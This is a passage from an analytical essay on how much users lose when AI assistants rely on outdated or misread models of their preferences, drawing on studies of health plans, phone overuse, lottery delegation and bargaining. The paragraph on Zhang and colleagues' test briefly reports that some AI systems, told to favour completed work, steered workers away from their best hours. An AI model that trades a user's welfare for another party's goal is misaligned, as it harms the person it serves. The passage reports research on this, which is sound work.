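The employees' old choices became worse because prices changed, even if their preferences stayed the same. An assistant that stored only "Ana has the comprehensive plan" would repeat their mistake. If it instead stored how much she dislikes large medical bills, it could compare the plans again each year, and its advice could stay good for as long as that dislike lasted. The $2,032 is therefore evidence of how expensive an outdated *choice* can become when the stakes are high, but the loss from an outdated *preference* could be larger or smaller.

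Correcting the mistake for everyone can also leave consumers worse off. In *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2011; revised version in the *American Economic Review*, 2013), a policy that reduces inertia makes consumers better off if premiums stay fixed. But if healthier people leave the comprehensive plan, its premiums rise to cover the sicker people who remain, and more people leave. Once Handel allows prices to adjust, the policy makes consumers worse off on the whole and doubles the existing welfare loss from this sorting. If accurate assistants chose insurance for millions of people, adding up each person's gain at today's prices would therefore overstate the benefit. This problem is less likely with dinner orders, because the price of a meal doesn't depend on the customers' health.

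### Phone use that people do not want

The health-plan study measures lost money. In *Digital Addiction* (2021, revised and published in 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song instead measured how much time people spend on their phones against their own earlier wishes. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

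Researchers randomly gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Nobody had to use it, but 78% set limits that affected their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool, which they would have little reason to do if they were happy with their phone use without it.

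Other participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less a day during those weeks and 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Using an economic model that combines both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems.

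Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, convert this into a welfare loss of $4.62 per person over three weeks. Across 254 million American social media users, that comes to about $20.3 billion a year.

The loss per person is small. Forty-eight unwanted minutes a day add up to nearly 17 hours over three weeks, so each unwanted hour costs less than 30 cents. The formula for smooth choices helps explain this, because it implies that the first minute beyond what someone would have planned is almost worth having and only later minutes do much harm. The loss must therefore fall mainly on heavy users. If it grew with the square of the unwanted time, and someone with 48 unwanted minutes a day lost $4.62, someone with 10 would lose about 20 cents and someone with 100 about $20. In the experiment, self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes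 a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The results also depend on how welfare is measured. The dollar figure reflects what people would choose in advance, which is close to a reflective preference. The effects on experienced wellbeing were modest. The payments raised an overall wellbeing index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, although the survey covered at most six weeks of reduced use.

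These estimates don't directly measure the welfare cost of a preference model. The experiment did not vary the ranking of posts or videos, so it can't show how much of the unwanted time comes from systems that learn what people will click and how much from the apps' other features. It took place in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos became as common as they are now. The participants had chosen to join and were not representative of Americans, though reweighting the sample to match the population increased the estimated effect. People can also overuse apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

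### AI agents that choose for people

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, received only a person's instructions, while another received only their 13 choices. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare their answers with the agents' predictions. Their bonus depended on one randomly selected decision, either their own or an agent's.

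| What the agent received | Agreement with the 267 participants' new choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's earlier choices | 74% |

Two well-chosen earlier decisions were as useful as the written instructions. The problem seems to be how people write instructions. When Claude wrote them from a person's earlier choices, agreement rose to 73%. Participants often used words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude's instructions mentioned expected value more often.

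An agreement rate still measures only accuracy, and the differences between types of question suggest how misleading it could be as a guide to welfare. Mistakes on the "easy" pairs would probably be expensive, because one lottery was clearly better or the average payouts differed widely. The agent that saw people's choices matched them on 99% of easy pairs, compared with 95% for the agent that read instructions. Most errors came from harder pairs, where the average payouts were closer, and from pairs designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. The 26% of choices that the better agent got wrong may therefore have cost people little. But the agent with instructions made five times as many errors on easy pairs, so the three-point gap in overall agreement may understate the advantage of learning from choices.

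Ellis and Huang could check this with data they already have. They fitted a utility function to each participant's first 13 choices, and it predicted the new choices about as well as the better agent did. They could use the same function to estimate how much money each wrong choice would have cost the person receiving the lottery.

The experiment lasted an average of 27 minutes, too short for either agent to become outdated. It also doesn't clearly show whether to follow someone's instructions or their choices when the two reflect different standards. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the new questions. When Claude received written instructions that conflicted with the person's choices, it followed the instructions 67% of the time, and a version based on GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. With lotteries, the conflict probably comes mostly from poorly written instructions. But if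 Ana writes "no videos after eleven" and then watches until one, the instructions may be closer to her reflective preference.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, describe the cost of delegation in a mathematical model. An AI agent chooses how many hours someone works. It ranks the options by its own representation of the worker's welfare, plus any other goal it has, such as completing more tasks for a platform. The *allocation welfare gap* is

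$$\Delta = U(\text{agent's choice}) - U(\text{the worker's own choice})$$

where $U$ is the worker's true utility. The model assumes that workers choosing for themselves would pick the best available option, so $\Delta$ is zero or negative and the welfare loss is $-\Delta$. If Ana's hearty choices at month 6 are slips, that assumption fails for her, and an assistant that always orders light produces a positive gap.

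Zhang and colleagues also point out that a large departure from the best choice can be almost harmless while a small one is harmful. Suppose one agent has a worker doing four hours too many a week, with a curvature of 0.01, and another has someone doing one hour too many, with a curvature of 1. Under the formula for smooth choices, the losses are 0.08 and 0.5, so the smaller error causes about six times the loss.

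Their main result is a proof that two groups of workers can have the same incomes, and change them by the same amount when taxes change, even though the effect on welfare differs. An outside observer who sees only incomes therefore can't infer the effect on welfare. A company that looks only at its order log has the same problem. Thirty hearty dinners lowered Ana's welfare by 12 units at month 6, but the same dinners would not have lowered the welfare of a customer who still loved stew.

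They also tested how well five AI systems carry out an objective, using invented workers and a score for each number of hours worked. When the systems saw the scores and were told to maximise them for the worker, they picked the best option every time. When additional instructions favoured completed work, Claude mostly kept to the best option, while some of the other systems chose longer hours and some chose shorter ones. In a separate test, the systems' rankings agreed much less with the intended scores when the systems had only a formula, and hardly at all when they had only the underlying facts. An agent with correct information about the user can therefore still cause a welfare loss if it fails to work out which option that information favours. Because the workers were invented, these results show that such errors are possible but not how much they would harm real people.

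None of these studies measures how much users lose as an AI model of their preferences ages. The gift, insurance and phone studies measure losses but do not test such a model, and the lottery experiment tests one for less than half an hour. Research that does follow ageing models, such as Spotify's tests of its music recommendations, mostly measures accuracy. Combining a loss from one study with a rate of decline in accuracy from another would be little better than a guess, because nobody knows whether the errors that build up with age affect trivial choices or important ones.

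### Can users simply correct the model or leave?

If the stew keeps arriving after Ana has stopped liking it, she can tell the assistant to stop, or she can switch to a different assistant. On this view, a bad model does little lasting damage because the user won't put up with it.

This is partly right for visible mistakes that keep recurring. If Ana has a one-in-ten chance of speaking up after each unwanted dinner, she will eat about ten of them first and lose about 4 units, instead of 12 over the month. But if speaking up takes effort equivalent to 0.5 units, it isn't worth doing to avoid a single dinner that would lose her 0.4. She will do it only if she realises that the mistake will continue. Corrections also come too late for a loan or a non-refundable ticket.

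The evidence suggests that people leave many costly mistakes uncorrected. Waldfogel's students exchanged fewer than 10% of their gifts, and the estimated losses already account for those exchanges. The employees in Handel's study could have changed plans but on average lost about $2,000 a year by not switching. Allcott and colleagues note that people rarely use the time limits built into most phones and platforms, although 89% of participants used the experimental version when a survey guided them through it. Much of this may be because correcting a mistake takes effort or doesn't occur to people, so an assistant could help by asking whether they want to make a change.

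Users may also misjudge which model serves them better. Ellis and Huang asked participants to decide whether an agent should use their instructions or their past choices. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly better than chance.

People can also overrule good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI "advisor" suggested moves that players could change, and in another a "delegate" moved for them when they asked it to. When asked which help they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the advisor and 19% picked the delegate. Yet groups with the delegate earned more than groups without AI, but groups with the advisor did not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to players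 ignoring the advisor's suggestions or changing them for the worse.

The delegate's advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several kinds of help (p = 0.10). Players had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took about ten of them, which left less time to consider its advice. The experiment also fixed what each chip was worth to each player, so it provides little evidence about an assistant with an outdated view of its user. It does suggest that giving users the final say can introduce errors as well as remove them.

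The user's ability to leave is an even weaker safeguard. Ana will keep an assistant whose bad dinners lower her welfare by 12 units a month if it saves her 50 units of shopping and planning, so her staying doesn't show that its model is accurate. A new assistant would also have to learn about her allergy and her running from scratch, and would make mistakes while it did. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two decision-making systems, people quit only when the app is worth nothing to them.

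The timing of a correction matters too. If Ana overrides her own limit at midnight, the assistant may treat an impulse as a change of mind. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied whether participants who reached a limit could extend it immediately, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. A short wait could work like Alice's one-day delay, but the researchers say the right amount of delay is still an open question.
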